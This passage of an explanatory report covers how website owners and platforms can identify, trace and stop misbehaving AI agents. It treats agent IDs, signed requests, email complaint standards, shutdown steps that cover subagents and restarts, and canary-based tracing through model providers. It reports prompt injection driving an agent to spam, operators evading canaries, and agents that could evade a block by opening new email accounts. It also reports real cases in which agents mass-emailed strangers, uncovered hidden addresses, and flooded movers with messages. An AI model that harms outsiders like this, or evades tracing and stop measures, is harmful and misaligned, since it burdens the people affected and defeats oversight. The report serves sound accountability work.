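An agent identifier is a label, so it takes much less work to provide than a key. Chan and colleagues suggest a format with two parts, such as `examplebot-2.1:7f3a9c`. All agents of the same type share the part before the colon, and the part after it identifies one instance, which is roughly one user's session with the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares instances to the numbered processes on a computer, where one process can end while the others keep running.

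In 2024 Chan and colleagues described how such a label could help stop an agent. In their scenario, a user leaves an agent running to recommend things to buy and watch, and the agent gives its ID to every service it uses. A fault or a prompt injection then makes it spam discussion forums and flood other services with malformed requests, and the user doesn't notice. The services block the agent and report its ID to the deployer, the company that runs it. After several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down and tell the user.

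The services could instead revoke the agent's API tokens, but a token identifies a user or a device to only one service, so a forum and a search engine that each revoked one would have no shared label for the agent in their complaints. An ID lets the deployer connect complaints that would be weak on their own. One report of odd edits might be a misunderstanding, but reports about `7f3a9c` from a wiki, a forum and a guesthouse on the same morning are hard to dismiss.

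Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an attentive user with a good interface could stop the agent without any ID. They present IDs as a backup for users who are careless or have many agents running in the background. They also acknowledge that a deployer might not respond.

The rules for assigning IDs affect how long a complaint stays useful. One tentative suggestion is that a session should keep its ID when the user closes and reopens it, so that a complaint about Monday's edits would still lead to the agent on Tuesday. But a user who copied the same instructions into a new session would get a new ID, and the platform would have to connect the two sessions itself.

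A forged label could get an innocent customer's agent stopped. A platform could prevent most such forgeries by sending the label in an HTTP header and signing it, which RFC 9421 allows for any header.

A genuine label creates a different problem, because sites could record it and share their records with each other. Chan and colleagues liken this to tracking people with cookies, and they warn that businesses or political actors could write prompts to influence particular agents and, through them, their users. By the same reasoning, an attacker who knew the label of an agent with access to a company's bank account would know which visitor to target with a prompt injection.

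A platform could avoid much of this by using a different label for the agent at each site. The volunteer might see `7f3a9c` and the forum `b20e51`, and only the platform would know that both refer to the same agent. That is enough for a stop request, because the platform is the one that has to add up the reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes a similar point about legal identity, which a trusted intermediary could hold without making it public.

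Progress since these proposals has been slow. Web Bot Auth doesn't define an agent identifier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which users delegate limited authority to an agent, with a clear chain of accountability. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, and there is no common format. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, which discusses the subject, says there is no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, or who controls it, before dealing with it.

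### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a way for sites to tell apart the users behind a shared agent. Cloudflare's partner in the proposal is Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a credential meant to prove that its holder is a unique human.

The two companies illustrate the problem with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords but can't tell which one, so it can only ban Ezra, and she can no longer run errands there for the other three. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes four tiers of identification that a site could require, depending on the risk. The right-hand column below applies them to the volunteer's wiki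 and is not part of the proposal.

| Tier | What the site can recognise | What the volunteer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the shared agent | "Find out which of your agents is editing my wiki, and stop it" |
| Session | All requests from one agent instance in a session | "Stop this session" |
| Account | One user's requests across sessions | "Keep this user's agents off my wiki, including new ones" |
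| Unique | One person everywhere, through something like a government ID or World ID | The same, even if the user opens another account |

The session tier would be enough for most stop requests, because the volunteer only needs to give the platform a label it can look up and doesn't need to know who the user is. The account tier would help if the user kept starting new sessions, but it also makes the user easier to track.

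The proposal would also require operators to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare will ask operators for evidence of such controls before it grants them verified status. That would go well beyond the continuous checks introduced in Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), which cover whether verified bots honour robots.txt and the 429 status code. A bot could pass both checks even if its operator ignored every complaint.

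Most of this is still a plan. The companies intend to take the problems to the IETF but have given no timelines. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. Both founders would gain from its success, since Cloudflare sells bot management and Tools for Humanity issues one of the credentials that would qualify for the top tier. Cloudflare's argument concerns agents on remote machines and, according to Rijo, treats agents on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, separately.

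Some Cloudflare customers can already apply a firewall rule to a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account. This lets them block that account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, but it doesn't stop the agent itself. It also depends on logins and sign-ups, so it wouldn't help a wiki that accepts anonymous edits.

### What to put in a complaint

Until platforms offer session labels, the volunteer has to describe the requests well enough for somebody to find them. The Web Bot Auth drafts don't explain how to do this, but the contents of a signed request suggest what would work. Suppose that ExampleBot signs the method and path of each request and includes a nonce. Her message might look like this:

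```
To: bot-team@example.com
Subject: URGENT: your agent is making 40 edits a minute on my wiki

I run townhistory.example. An agent that signs with your key is
rewriting its pages. Please stop it from editing my wiki now. It seems
to be malfunctioning, so please also check what it is doing elsewhere.

First edit:       6 October 2026, 10:00:00 UTC
Latest edit:      6 October 2026, 10:25:00 UTC
Example:          POST /wiki/Old_Mill
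IP address:       192.0.2.77
Signature-Input:  [the whole header, copied from the log]
Signature:        [the whole header, copied from the log]

I have attached the headers and text of ten edits.
Please reply to owner@townhistory.example.
```

Each detail narrows the search in a different way:

| Detail | What the platform can do with it |
|---|---|
| Signature and the signed parts of the request | Check that its own key made the signature |
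| Key identifier | Choose the right key, and perhaps the right product if it uses several |
| Nonce | Find the exact request, if it logs nonces |
| Time, with the time zone | Search a few seconds of its logs |
| Site, method and path | Exclude agents that were elsewhere or were only reading |
| IP address | Find the machine that the request left from |
| Text of the edit | Compare it with what the agent wrote in the session |

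The volunteer should send several edits as examples, because one log entry may be missing and her clock or the platform's may be a few seconds off. Unless she is sure who reads the mailbox, she should also wait until the signatures in her examples have expired, so that nobody can reuse them.

### From the complaint to the session

The platform can start by checking one of the signatures against its public key. It needs to have kept its old public keys, since it may have removed the relevant one from the directory. A valid signature shows that the request came through the platform's signing system, or that somebody has stolen its key.

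The operator then looks for the session that requested the signature. The signed text includes the site's name and the time, so the signing software must have had both. A platform can log at least these two details alongside the session. If it also logs the nonce, it can find the session with one search.

The operator can also search for the signature, but it isn't always unique. Ed25519, the signature scheme in the earlier example, always produces the same signature from the same key and text. If two of the platform's agents visit the wiki in the same second and their signatures cover only the minimum, the signed text is the same for both. Their signatures are then identical, even if one agent is reading a page and the other is replacing it. A nonce prevents this. Signing the method and path also prevents it, unless both agents are doing the same thing to the same page.

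If the platform has logged neither nonces nor signatures, it can look for the agent by elimination. Of its 5,000 agents, perhaps three visited townhistory.example between 10:00 and 10:25. One was collecting opening hours for a tourist, another was summarising the town's history for a student, and only the third submitted edits. Elimination is easier for a small site because few agents visit it. On Wikipedia, the same search might leave hundreds of candidates, and the platform would need the page and the exact second.

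None of this works without logs that link requests to sessions. These logs also record every site a customer's agent has visited, so a platform has a good privacy reason to delete them after a while. The operator is much more likely to find the session if a complaint arrives in the first hour than if it arrives three months later, as it would have on DseWiki. Even when the logs still exist, a complaint that gives the time and the site's name can spare the operator a search on the scale of OpenAI's 50 petabytes.

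The guesthouse owner can send the original email as an attachment, because ordinary forwarding usually drops the DKIM signature and the Message-ID, a header with a code that the sending software creates for each message. If the travel company's mail system records which agent session requested each message, the company can use the Message-ID to find the session.

### How much proof to ask for

If a platform stopped agents whenever a stranger asked, people would soon send requests to cause trouble. A rival hotel could pose as the guesthouse owner and ask for the travel company's agent to stop contacting her, so that she lost the bookings. Somebody might also invent a complaint to learn who an agent's user is, so the platform's reply should never name the user.

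The complainant doesn't have to prove her name. She has to show that she controls the site or received the message, and there are several ways to do it:

| Evidence | What it shows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Signed headers from the unwanted request | She has data that normally only the sender, her server and its proxy would see | Somebody may have leaked the log |
| A code from the platform, placed in a fixed file on the site | She controls the site's files | Some hosts don't let their customers add such a file |
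| The same code in the domain's DNS records | She controls the domain | She can't add it if the wiki uses her host's domain |
| An email from the site's domain with a valid DKIM signature | The domain's mail server signed the message | Anyone with a mailbox at the domain could send it |
| The original unwanted email, with its DKIM signature | The agent's mail system sent the message | Anyone who has received a copy can produce it |
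| A reply to a code sent to the affected mailbox | She can read that mailbox | The platform has to send her yet another message |

Certificate authorities, which issue certificates for secure websites, already use the file and DNS methods to check who controls a domain. Software can complete either check in seconds. The file must be one that visitors can't edit, because on a wiki, for example, an impostor could paste the code into an ordinary page and falsely pass the check as the owner.

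Signed headers are the most convenient evidence because the volunteer already has them. A troublemaker would also find it hard to use them to disrupt an agent's work on other sites. He could lure the agent to his own website, save its signed requests and complain about them, but the signatures cover his site's name, so they support only a request that the agent leave that site alone.

How much proof the platform needs depends on what a forged request could do. A request to stop contacting someone affects one site or one mailbox. If the request is false, the user's agent loses access to that site until somebody corrects the mistake, but if it is genuine, the agent could make another 2,400 edits during each hour of checking. It therefore makes sense for the platform to block the agent from the wiki at once and check the volunteer's claim afterwards.

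Stopping an agent entirely affects people who have no part in the dispute. The guesthouse owner can decide who writes to her, but not whether the traveller's agent finishes booking his train. If she asks for a complete stop, the platform should treat her message as a report of a malfunction and use its own logs of what the agent has been doing to decide. It should stop an agent that has edited 30 wikis against their rules, no matter who reported it, but not one that has only sent one polite enquiry.

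The platform can also suspend the session while it investigates. A suspended agent keeps its work and can resume, so a false complaint only delays the user. The delay may still be serious if the agent is halfway through a purchase, but if the platform waits until it is certain, a malfunctioning agent can continue to harm outsiders. Chan and colleagues advise against relying on an ID as the only evidence in an investigation, because innocent users may lack the expertise to show that the ID system has failed. The same caution applies to any single item in a complaint.

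### Two models from email

Email has had to deal with unwanted automated messages for decades, and two of its standards match these two kinds of request fairly well.

RFC 8058, published in 2017, defines one-click unsubscribe. The sender adds two headers to each message:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://travel.example/stop/k7Qp2xVn9R>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

The recipient's mail program can then show an "unsubscribe" button. When she presses it, the program or mail service sends a POST request to the address in the first header, and the sender removes her from the list. She doesn't have to log in, write a message or give a reason.

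The code at the end of the address, `k7Qp2xVn9R`, identifies the recipient and the list that the request concerns. It should be hard to guess, so whoever presents it has almost certainly seen the message. The sender must also cover both headers with a DKIM signature, which prevents anyone else from inserting a false address. The request has to be a POST because security software often opens the links in a message to inspect them. If opening the link were enough, the software would unsubscribe people who had never asked.

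Someone who receives a forwarded copy of the email could also press the unsubscribe button, but the original recipient would lose only one sender's messages. The standard accepts weak proof of who is asking because the request is so limited. Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to support the standard since 2024, so the method works on a very large scale.

The travel company could add the same headers to its agent's enquiries. When the guesthouse owner pressed the button, the company would add her address to a list of people its agents may not contact. The software that sends the mail should enforce that list, because an agent that was only told about it might forget the instruction or find a reason to ignore it.

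RFC 9477, an experimental specification from 2023, suits broader complaints. It lets a sender state where a mailbox provider, such as Gmail, should send complaints about a message:

```
CFBL-Address: complaints@travel.example; report=arf
CFBL-Feedback-ID: 7f3a9c:Tq81mZ
```

When the recipient marks the message as spam, the mailbox provider can send a report containing the message or its headers to the first address. `arf` is a standard format for such reports, so software can read them. Senders previously had to register with each mailbox provider separately to receive these reports.

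The second header is optional and contains a label that only the sender needs to understand. An operator could put an agent identifier there, as in this example, and group the reports by session. The specification recommends including a part that is hard to forge, so that an attacker can't invent complaints about messages that were never sent. A DKIM signature must cover the headers, as with one-click unsubscribe.

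A recipient who reports spam has no right to demand that the sender stop, but 50 reports about session `7f3a9c` in an hour would be a good reason to suspend it.

Neither standard covers web requests. A platform could adapt the idea by sending a signed header with each request, containing a complaints address and a session code. The volunteer's wiki software could then show a "report this agent" button beside each edit. No Web Bot Auth draft defines such a header, and the button would appear only if the wiki's developers built it. The agent that the traveller connects to his own Gmail account is harder to cover, because its messages look like ordinary personal mail.

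### Ending the run

To keep an agent away from one site, the platform can add the site to a blocklist in the software that sends its agents' requests. To stop the agent entirely, it has to deal with everything that could continue the work:

1. **Disable restarts.** The platform should do this first. If it ends the session while a monitoring program is still set to restart the agent, a new session with a new identifier may replace the old one within seconds.

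2. **End the session and empty its queue.** The agent may already have handed over 200 edits for another program to submit. Those edits will go ahead unless somebody deletes them.

3. **Revoke its credentials.** The platform should cancel the passwords, access tokens and API keys that the agent used, or ask the user to do so. This also disables copies that the platform has missed, though some tokens remain valid until they expire.

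4. **Find its subagents.** Any agents that it started can keep running without it. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent's ID to the IDs of its "ancestors" and "descendants", so that the operator can follow the links in both directions.

5. **Check that the activity has stopped.** The platform should watch its logs for further requests to the site from the same account, in case the user starts again.

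The fourth task is hardest when the subagents run elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that starts several others through different companies and directs them to make scam phone calls. Each company can stop only the agents it runs. Investigators need the links between the agents' IDs, and perhaps a warrant for the companies' logs, to find the agent that started the others and the user behind it. A user can also combine agents hosted by two companies into a third that runs on his own computer, and neither company would know about it.

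The platform then has to tell the volunteer when the agent stopped, whether it has stopped altogether or only been kept off her wiki, and whether new sessions from the same user can still reach it. If the platform replies that it ended the session and its subagents at 10:31:20 UTC, she can compare that time with her list of recent changes. An edit at 10:31:21 was probably already on its way, but one at 10:45 means that the platform missed something or stopped the wrong agent, and she can send the platform the new headers.

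## Can an agent that does not identify itself be traced?

A platform can search its logs only if it receives the complaint. If the program on the volunteer's wiki sends no signature and identifies itself as Chrome, she doesn't know which platform to write to, and the IP address may lead only to a household's internet provider.

### Undeclared and disguised agents

In an interview with Help Net Security, Zohaib Ahmed sorts agents by how they present themselves. A declared agent names itself in its user agent string or in a signed header. An undeclared agent doesn't name itself but doesn't hide either, so a site can often recognise the software that controls the agent's browser. A disguised agent changes its stated identity or its browser's characteristics to look like an ordinary visitor.

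Many browsers under automated control set a flag that a page's scripts can read. Ahmed also looks at how the pointer moves, how quickly clicks follow one another, and whether many sessions are working towards the same goal. The volunteer might work out from signals like these that an agent is visiting her wiki, but she still wouldn't know whose it is, since many operators use the same automation software. Disguised agents are harder to spot, and Ahmed thinks detecting them is nearly impossible with traditional tools that rely on a browser's characteristics.

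An agent can be just as hard to recognise without any disguise. Suppose the traveller lets an agent use the Chrome browser on his laptop, where he is already logged in to a booking site. The site receives requests from his home IP address, with Chrome's real user agent string and his own cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser sends back to show who is logged in. All of this is genuine, but none of it shows that an agent is involved, so the site has no name to look up in a directory, no key to check and no card with a contact.

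The booking site knows its customer, so it can email him and ask him to stop the agent, though it can't be sure he was using one. The volunteer can't email the agent's operator if her wiki accepts anonymous edits.

### OpenAI's dots in the cloud and on a laptop

Maynard, a director at Akamai, which sells protection against bots, calls agents that do not identify themselves "silent". He gives Meta's Muse as an example. Some banks and retailers have banned such agents. He reports that OpenAI's dots, personal assistants launched in September 2026, are silent only when they fall back on the customer's own computer. When they browse from OpenAI's cloud, they sign their requests.

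According to OpenAI's help page on the cloud browser's signatures, Cloudflare displays the signed traffic as "dots, OpenAI". Akamai lists the same traffic as "ChatGPT Agent", so a site owner who complains should quote the signature rather than rely on the label in her dashboard.

The second half is plausible but less well documented. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users can connect a dot to their own PC. OpenAI's instructions for checking signatures cover only the cloud browser. On the user's computer, a dot can work through a Chrome extension that uses the person's existing profile, cookies and signed-in sessions, much like the agent on the traveller's laptop. OpenAI could sign those requests, but doing so would be awkward because it would have to either put a private key on the customer's machine, where the customer could copy it, or have its own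 servers sign every request. Anyone with a dot could settle the question by repeating Willison's test, this time asking it to open the header-displaying page from a connected computer.

Blocking a dot may make it harder to trace. Maynard quotes OpenAI as telling customers to ask the dot to try the connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the milder advice to try another website or open the page in one's own browser. If customers follow the advice Maynard quotes, a site owner who blocks a signed agent may see it return without the signature that was her best evidence of whose it is.

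Many people could use an agent this way. The Chrome Web Store showed about 7 million users for OpenAI's extension in October 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Not all of them will have let it send messages or fill in forms. In December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were available worldwide on its Plus plan.

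Even an agent in the cloud may leave its requests unsigned if signing is not turned on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation that its browser for agents signs requests "when enabled".

### Two halves of the evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing such agents through the language models they use. Many agents call a model on another company's servers. An agent needs an account to do this, even if it hides its name from outsiders, and the company records each call against that account.

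Five parties take part in the scheme:

| Party | In the volunteer's case | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The volunteer | The edits, their times and the IP address |
| Authority | An organisation that model providers trust to make requests, perhaps her hosting company | The same, plus whatever it plants for the agent to read |
| Agent | The program rewriting her pages | The pages it loads |
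| Operator | Whoever deployed the program | The agent's instructions, tools and logs |
| Model provider | The company whose model the agent calls | The text going into and out of the model, with the time, session and account |

The volunteer can see the edits but not the account behind them, while the provider, which can see the account, has no reason to search millions of sessions for her wiki. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in a similar position in July 2026 until their investigators shared their findings with each other.

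A watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider builds into its model's output, wouldn't link an agent to its operator. Chocron and colleagues point out that it shows at best which model wrote a text, and thousands of operators may use that model.

### Planting a canary

A canary is distinctive content that somebody places where an agent will read it. One of Chocron and colleagues' examples is a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a customer-support message. On the volunteer's wiki it could be an archive number at the foot of the page about the old mill. If her hosting company acted as the authority, the search would go like this:

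1. The host adds "Archive no. OM-7T4Q19" to the page.
2. The server's log shows that the agent loaded the page at 10:31. The host allows five minutes on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks, which gives a window from 10:26 to 10:36.
3. The host doesn't know which model the agent uses, so it sends the code and the window to every provider that takes part.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window for one whose input contains the code. The search runs on the provider's own systems, so the host doesn't see anybody's conversations.
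5. The provider with a match looks up the account. It can then warn the operator, slow the agent down, or suspend or terminate the account. It can also pass the result to the authority for an investigation.

The volunteer's notice, "Please stop editing this wiki", worked only if the model followed it. An archive number contains no instruction, so a model that ignores instructions in web pages will still process the number, which leaves a record at the provider.

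If an agent accepts messages, the authority can send it a canary directly. For example, the guesthouse owner could put a code from the authority in her reply to the next enquiry. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go. This is easy on the volunteer's wiki, because the agent keeps coming back to the same pages. Prediction is harder when an agent visits each company only once, though the authority may be able to guess the next company if the agent is working down a list. A wrong guess does little harm, since a canary that no agent reads produces no match.

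### The odds of a chance match

Chocron and colleagues define a lexical canary as a distinctive sequence, such as the archive number, that the provider finds by matching its text. Somebody else's session could contain the same sequence by coincidence.

The number has six random characters after the prefix. If each can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, there are 36⁶ possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. If a provider has a million sessions in the ten-minute window and, pessimistically, every one contains a random code in the same format, the expected number of chance matches is 1,000,000 ÷ 2.2 billion, or about 0.0005. That is about one chance match in every 2,200 such searches.

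Searching only a ten-minute window keeps chance matches rare. A search of 30 days would cover 4,320 such windows. With a million new sessions in each, that would be 4.3 billion sessions and about two chance matches. The authority could avoid even those by using a longer code. In their security tests, Chocron and colleagues used version 4 UUIDs, standard identifiers with 122 random bits, which allow about 5 × 10³⁶ values.

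A more realistic problem is that a second agent reads the same page. If a student's agent loads it at 10:33, the provider will find the archive number in the student's session too. The host can prevent this by generating a new code for every page view, so each code matches one request from one IP address.

The authority may not always need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues also count any sufficiently long passage that the agent read as a lexical canary, as long as it is unique within the time window. Few other sessions are likely to have contained the volunteer's account of the old mill between 10:26 and 10:36.

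Their protocol searches only the model's input, but they assume that the provider also logs its output. A provider could therefore search the logged output for the text of the unwanted edit. This would fail if the operator's software changed the text before posting it, or if the model wrote only part of it. If the search worked, it could trace an agent that had already left, provided the logs still existed. That would have suited DseWiki, where the researchers arrived after the agents had gone.

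### Canaries made of meaning

Ordinary processing can destroy a code. A voice agent may mishear it, and an agent that summarises earlier messages may leave it out. For these cases, and for operators who try to avoid being traced, Chocron and colleagues propose semantic canaries, which the provider recognises by their meaning, style or structure instead of their exact words. Examples are an angry caller and a web page organised like a shop's catalogue.

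Many callers are angry, so one such property is not enough to identify an agent. The authority therefore picks several properties at random from a long list, keeps the selection secret, and works them all into what the agent will read. There are 98,280 ways to pick five properties from a list of 28. The provider runs a classifier, a program that estimates which properties are present, on every session in the window. The provider reports a match if the classifier finds enough of the five in a session, say four. Requiring all five would reduce false matches but miss more of the marked sessions.

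### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested both types of canary in three settings. They simulated the provider's side and did not search a real company's logs.

For conversations, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, write 200,000 chats of 12 turns each, covering 41 everyday scenarios. For the web, they planted canaries in 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. For hacking, they built an agent on Qwen 3.5-9B and gave it 15 security puzzles, each a deliberately vulnerable website with a hidden "flag" to find.

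When nobody interfered, the search recovered every exact code in the conversations and every UUID in the hacking tests. On web pages, the software that prepares a page for the agent sometimes dropped the code before it reached the model. Chocron and colleagues plotted only the best-performing visible codes. Ordinary extraction tools kept almost all of these, and when a language model did the extraction, each got through more than 60% of the time.

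The next table gives the results for semantic canaries. Each marked page, conversation or session contained five planted properties, and a match required four of them, or three in conversations.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, operator evades without knowing the list of properties | Found, operator evades and knows the list | False matches among unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
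| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rates are based on about 200,000 unmarked web pages and 180,000 unmarked conversations, but only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, so a single error adds 0.7 percentage points to the hacking rate. Chocron and colleagues also warn that their marked web and hacking examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with and may have made the marked examples easier to find.

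At a false match rate of 1.5%, a search of a million sessions flags about 15,000 innocent ones. Chocron and colleagues can lower the rate for conversations to 0.20% by planting nine properties and requiring six to match, but that still flags about 2,000 innocent sessions and finds only 79.0% of the marked ones. A provider's real mix of sessions may produce more or fewer errors than the test data. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, which is reasonable, but the team can't suspend 2,000 accounts to stop one agent.

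The authority could shorten the list by planting a fresh set of properties on another day and keeping only the accounts that match both times. If the errors were independent, about four innocent accounts in a million would match twice, but the chance of finding the right account both times would fall to about 62% (0.79²).

Searching for exact codes probably takes a manageable amount of computing. Chocron and colleagues timed searches over 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens, the numbered fragments that models process, took about half as long as searching it character by character. A million sessions of the same length as the documents would be about 77 times the largest test, but a provider can divide the work among many machines. Semantic canaries need more computing because the classifier has to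 score every session, and the provider must keep the data needed for scoring until the search is over.

### The price of evading the trace

An operator who wants to stay hidden will try to keep canaries from reaching the model. Chocron and colleagues concede that exact codes offer no security against this, but argue that semantic canaries do because they use properties the agent needs for its task. For example, a scam agent that can't detect a caller's mood will be worse at manipulating him, so the operator has to choose between hiding the agent and having it work well.

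The hacking tests give this some support. The agent solved 46% of its puzzles in ordinary conditions. When Chocron and colleagues planted six semantic properties, it solved 39% if the operator did not try to evade detection and 17% if he tried to and knew the list of properties. With seven properties, it solved 31% and 9%. With five, however, it did slightly better under evasion, solving 25.0% against 21.4%, which they attribute to the small sample of 28 sessions. The detection rates in the table come from tests with five properties, so there is no reliable estimate of how evasion affected the agent's success rate in those tests.

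Tracing is least reliable for conversations, where an operator who knew the list cut detection from 96.4% to 19.2%. Planting nine properties raised detection to 92% of the marked conversations when the provider required only two of the nine, and to 47% when it required four, but the lower requirement also lets in more false matches. The operator's countermeasures removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, which would be a problem for an agent that has to remember what a customer ordered.

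An operator who wanted to be certain of avoiding a match would have to give up a large share of the agent's ordinary work. Chocron and colleagues put the loss at 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. This would be a serious problem for a scammer, whose agent would have to ignore about five callers in six. Losing nearly half the pages may matter much less to someone collecting them in bulk.

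The volunteer may never face this contest. If the agent's operator is careless and doesn't know it is editing her wiki, he has no reason to filter out archive numbers, and an exact code will be enough.

### Where the search can fail

The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no outside company has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents use hosted models, which are cheaper to set up and more powerful, and that criminals use them for the same reasons. An operator who cares more about staying hidden than about performance can still run their own model instead.

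The provider of a hosted model may not have a log either. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data, and can choose zero retention. OpenAI may then have no record to find, even if someone asks within hours.

The provider also has to cooperate. Chocron and colleagues assume that it searches honestly and doesn't alert the operator. But what a provider may do with its customers' data depends partly on its contracts with them. For example, separate customer agreements, rather than OpenAI's European privacy policy, govern content that OpenAI processes for customers of its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models.

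If even one provider refuses to take part, the search may miss the agent, since the authority usually can't tell which model an agent uses. An authority tracing the matplotlib agent, which switched between providers, would have had to ask all of them, although a match at any one would have been enough to identify an account.

Even a correct match may lead to an account that isn't the operator's. If the travel company's agent runs on HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI will find the code in calls from HubSpot's account. OpenAI would do better to pass the code to HubSpot than to suspend that account. HubSpot could then search its own records for the customer. If HubSpot had attached an agent identifier to the call, OpenAI could use that instead.

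If the agent runs on a stolen API key, the account leads only to the victim of the theft. But the provider can cancel the key, which cuts off the agent's access to the model and may stop the run even if the trace doesn't identify the operator.

On DseWiki, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. With a canary, the moderator's authority would have had to ask OpenAI to search for its own agents. OpenAI could have found them more easily than any outsider, but nobody else could have checked its answer. Chocron and colleagues do not address the case of a provider that protects the operator.

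### Who may ask for a search

The volunteer couldn't request a search herself. Chocron and colleagues would let only an authority request one, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company, and it would have to prove its identity to the provider. The provider would check that each request had a legitimate basis, limit how many an authority could make, and keep a record for auditors. The volunteer would first have to persuade one of these authorities that 40 edits a minute on a local history wiki deserve its attention, and her request could stall at that step.

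Letting anyone request a search would be dangerous, though. A harasser could send a code to a woman who has an agent read her email, then ask the provider whose account received it. A government could plant codes on a dissident website to find out whose agents read it. Either could claim to be the victim of an unwanted agent, so the authority has to see evidence of the harm as well as the code.

The search also affects people whose agents have done nothing wrong. To find one archive number, the provider's software scans every session in the window. Searching for an exact code is a limited intrusion, since the software ignores any text without it. A semantic search is more troubling because its false matches could expose strangers' conversations to an abuse team. It also requires the provider to classify everybody's sessions by subject and mood, and an authority could misuse those classifications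 to look for people who discuss a particular topic. Chocron and colleagues recommend that somebody at the provider review a match before acting on it, and that providers set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm.

A stop request requires less disclosure than a criminal investigation, because the provider can suspend the account or contact its holder without revealing the holder's name, even to the authority.

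## Do operators act on stop requests from strangers?

Even if the volunteer's message reaches the right company, somebody there has to read it and decide to act. There appears to be no large study of how often operators of AI agents do. The evidence is a few cases that became news. Complaints that one polite email settles, or that nobody answers, rarely become news, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they do show what got an operator's attention.

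### The AI Village emails

The best-documented case involves an operator that never hid its identity. In its AI Village project, the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts, sets them a goal, and publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

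AI Digest, which operated the agents, reports in *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) that they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It had found his address with a trick that reveals the email address behind a code change on GitHub, even if the author's profile hides it.

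Pike posted a furious complaint on the social network Bluesky, with a screenshot taken about four hours after the email arrived. Two other well-known programmers complained by email. Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people was not kind, and to confirm that it had. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, wrote only "Stop."

The operator acted less than 20 hours after Pike's screenshot. When the agents started work on 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and added the rule to their prompt, the standing instructions they receive. About half an hour later he banned them from contributing code or comments on GitHub. The agents ended their email campaigns and turned to other work.

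Binksmith said in a public reply to Willison that the project made the change because Pike had reacted strongly and other people had responded more negatively than the project expected (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*).

The emails from Abramov and van Rossum may have had little influence on Binksmith's new rule. In AI Digest's account, which a language model wrote, the agent found them at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day. That must be wrong, because the agent's log shows it didn't email van Rossum until 18:28. The agent remarked that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", so it probably read them on 26 December, after Binksmith had announced the rule. Van Rossum had sent a clear stop request to the address the email came from, but an agent was reading that mailbox.

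The operator had also known about the problem for at least a month. In November the project published a blog post about roughly 300 emails that its agents had sent to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or fabrications, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Binksmith conceded that he and his colleagues should probably have changed the prompt then. They finally did so within a day of a famous programmer's public outburst, but the volunteer can't draw that kind of attention.

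Binksmith chose to instruct the agents instead of closing their email accounts. Willison first thought this was a poor solution, but then realised that closing the accounts would not have been enough either, because the agents had unrestricted use of a computer and could have signed up for free email elsewhere. Binksmith reported that the agents had complied so far.

The agent had signed its email "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such messages. Anthropic makes the model but had no part in running the project. The email also gave AI Village's web address, which readers could have used to find the operator.

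### Complaints that the agent reads first

In another case, a co-founder of the AI startup Plato asked an OpenAI dot to organise his office move and gave it access to his email. The Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that it sent about 300 messages over several days to movers, insurers and building managers, often three or four in a row to the same person. When someone suggested meeting at nine, it asked whether they meant Pacific time.

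The movers realized that they were writing to a bot and complained that they couldn't keep up with its questions. But the co-founder checked on the dot only because he still had no mover after several days. He then found one without it. If the dot had booked a mover, he might not have checked at all.

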